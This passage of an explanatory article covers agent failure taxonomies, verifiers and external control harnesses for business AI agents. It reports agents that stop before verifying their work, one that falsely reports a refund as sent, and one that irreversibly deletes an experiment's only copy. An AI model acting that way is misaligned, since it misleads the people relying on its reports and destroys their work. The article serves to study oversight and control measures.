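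Ma and colleagues conclude that faults within a single agent are relatively easy to repair. But they also found that blocks running a model or calling a tool were harder to repair than blocks containing code or templates, so a fault's location is not enough to predict how hard it will be to repair.

### Categories made for one system

MAST uses the same 14 categories for every system. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor, AdaMAST, which derives new categories from each system's own traces. It groups them by whether a repair would go in the surrounding software, one agent's role, or the system's knowledge of the subject. For a team of agents that solves maths problems, one category covers cases where the coordinator combines conflicting final answers.

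Language models write AdaMAST's categories without human labels. Four models then apply them to new traces, and the system revises the categories until the models' agreement reaches a kappa of 0.75. This shows that the categories are usable, but four models can agree on a wrong label, so the researchers also compared the labels with those of human experts on 117 traces. For broad areas of failure, kappa was 0.68 with AdaMAST's categories and 0.52 with the categories the dataset's creators had written by hand.

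Different systems do seem to need different categories. Across six subject areas, any two sets shared on average only 14% of their combined categories.

The clearest test of the categories used an optimiser, a program that repeatedly rewrites an agent system's code and keeps the versions that score well. After each round, the optimiser received feedback on what had gone wrong. On 655 new maths and science problems, the original system scored 84.6%. The optimised system scored 87.9% when the feedback was free text, 89.5% when it used MAST's fixed categories and 91.9% when it used AdaMAST's. Every system ran on GPT-5.4-mini.

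The free-text version used the same optimiser and number of rounds, so extra attempts do not explain AdaMAST's lead. However, each version ran only once on this benchmark, so the lead could be due to chance. AdaMAST also beat free-text feedback by 3.5 to 7.5 points on the other four benchmarks, and two of those comparisons used four or five runs each.

Agents can also use the categories as a checklist while they work. SWE-agent, a coding agent running on GPT-5, solved 25 of 50 software tasks without a checklist. It solved 30 when it paused to reflect in its own words, 34 with MAST's list and 35 with AdaMAST's. Most of the benefit over free reflection came from having any list of named failures, and using a list made for the system added one task. Claude Code, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded in 64.0% of 150 runs without a list, 67.3% with MAST's and 70.7% with AdaMAST's.

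The test closest to business work used 133 difficult questions about office documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 59 correctly without the checklist and 69 with it. The researchers ran this test once and did not match computation between the two conditions, so they don't treat the result as proof that the checklist helps.

### Choosing among finished runs

A company can raise its success rate without repairing anything by running each task several times and using a verifier to select the best run. The fair baseline is picking one of those runs at random, which gives the success rate of a single run.

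Such a verifier raised agents' success rates more with AdaMAST's categories than with MAST's. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with five runs per task, the verifier with AdaMAST's categories raised three agents' success rates from 61.8% to 73.0%, from 57.5% to 72.4%, and from 81.8% to 89.9%. With MAST's categories, the same agents reached 68.5%, 69.0% and 88.8%.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Scout, a small verifier with four billion parameters, on human labels of the first mistake in each run. Their 2,518 traces come from software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis, not from business workflows. Six large models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the failed software and computer-use runs. On a held-out test, Scout did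 better than the large models it was compared with.

Using Scout to select among runs raised the success rate from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The second result needs checking. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, and 90.2% of 89 is not a whole number. AdaMAST's third agent also started at 81.8%, and it solved only 89.9% of tasks in at least one of its five runs. If Scout chose from those same runs, no verifier could have scored above 89.9%.

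Selection is also hard to use for work that changes records. Five attempts at a refund could result in five payments, unless the agent works on a copy of the system or the company holds every payment until the verifier has chosen. The verifier may also select a corrupt success. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their traces, three quarters of them irreversible. In one run that passed, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of an experiment.

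Their traces also suggest that good feedback from outside the model matters more than noticing mistakes. In software engineering, the agents overlooked the first mistake when reasoning in 76% of cases, but still solved the task 72% of the time. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues explain that failing tests reveal coding errors and passing tests confirm the repair, whereas computer-use tasks offer less feedback of this kind. The two kinds of task also differ in other ways, and the researchers regard the comparison as preliminary.

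### Control outside the model

Business work rarely comes with ready-made tests, so a company has to build its own checks. Letting the model decide when it is finished is risky because it may stop too early, like the IT agents that ended their investigations before verifying a diagnosis.

One solution is a state machine, a program that defines the stages of a task and the permitted moves between them. For refunds, the stages might be "request received", "customer matched", "refund paid" and "closed". The agent could move to "customer matched" only by submitting a record whose email address matched the one in the request. It could close the ticket only if a database query found the $12 refund on that customer's account. The agent that chose record 2087 would have failed the first check at step 3, before any money moved. A message from the agent saying that the refund was on its way would not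 have satisfied either check.

In *Co-Sight Harness*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe such a system at ZTE, the Chinese telecoms company where they work. It runs three deployed workflows, each with more than 200 steps: turning telecoms requirements into designs, doing the same for other software, and adapting AI models to different chips.

In this system, every activity ends with an acceptance check, such as whether the required files exist and meet a minimum length. If the work fails the check, the system tells the agent why and lets it try again up to three times. The system stores progress outside the conversation, so the agent does not have to remember it. Agents can edit their work but not the rules that control it. A separate component reviews the results, and people approve high-risk actions. The system also searches for documents in new ways, because users describe what they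 want in business language while the company's documents use technical terms.

These checks work only if somebody writes them. Before the change, 7 of the 12 files meant to contain review rules were empty, and the work passed automatically.

On 120 cases from the telecoms workflow, the share agents completed without human help rose from 50% to 100%, and the average time fell from 440 to 159 minutes, with the same underlying model. The company introduced all the changes together, so this comparison can't show which of them helped.

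A case counts as completed when its final result passes the acceptance check, but a result can pass without being a good design. For the four main activities, the output contained between 59% and 78% of what the reference answers required. Requirements analysis missed its target of 80%. Some of the quality gains may shrink on new cases. In one activity, the share of relevant material found rose from 45% to 93% over six rounds of adjustments, but the developers measured all six rounds on cases from the same set of 120.

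Wang and colleagues ran a controlled test on 120 cases, with 13 repetitions, to separate the effects. The quality score in the table is F1, applied to missing and superfluous content.

| Version | Completed | Quality (F1) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 50% | 0.27 | 440 |
| With acceptance checks, stored progress and state machine | 75% | 0.33 | 250 |
| With better document search | 60% | 0.52 | 400 |
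| With both | 90% | 0.57 | 170 |
| With a longer prompt and more retries | 60% | 0.34 | 415 |

External control mainly helped agents finish and do so sooner, while better search mainly improved the content. The version in the last row comes close to providing the test that a repair has to pass, because it used as much computation as the full system. It completed 60% of cases, compared with 90% for the full system, so additional attempts explain only a small part of the improvement.

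A second test removed parts of the full system one at a time. Without the acceptance checks and the rework they trigger, completion fell from 88.3% to 65.8%. Without the document search, completion fell only to 84.2%, but the quality score dropped from 0.57 to 0.37.

ZTE's own staff built the system, chose the cases and measured the results. The two controlled tests supposedly used different cases, but three versions that appear in both have identical quality scores to the last digit, and two of the three also have identical times. These matches are hard to explain if the researchers measured each test separately. The direction of the results is plausible, but an outside team should repeat the tests before anyone relies on the exact gains.

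The other two workflows offer weaker evidence that the approach transfers. Two people who had not written the original system set it up for software design in four days, and the reported stability of the designs rose from 50% to 90%. One person took seven days to set it up for adapting models to chips. A job that had taken a day of manual work then took five hours, including human review.

### Short runs and human reviewers

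ZTE's long workflows are unusual. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combined a survey with interviews, found that 68% of deployed systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Errors compound less in short runs. At 98% accuracy per step, the earlier formula gives a success rate of about 82% for ten steps and less than 2% for 200. A person who reviews the work every ten steps serves much the same purpose as an acceptance check. The 68% figure describes systems from 2025, and companies may let newer models work for longer.

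The same study found that 74% of the systems relied mainly on human evaluation. People can judge work that no written rule covers, but their time limits how many runs a company can assess. Showing that a change raised the success rate from 75% to 90% takes roughly 100 runs of each version, and few companies have time to grade 200 runs by hand for every new prompt.

Wang and colleagues let people step back from reviewing an activity only when the tests cover it well, past verdicts have been stable, and a program can decide whether the work is complete. People still review high-risk and unfamiliar work and approve every change to the rules. A shop could meet these conditions for refunds of delivery charges, because a query can confirm the customer, the order and the amount. It could not easily meet them for a market analysis, because an acceptance check can confirm that a report has ten pages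 and cites its sources, but not that its conclusions are right.
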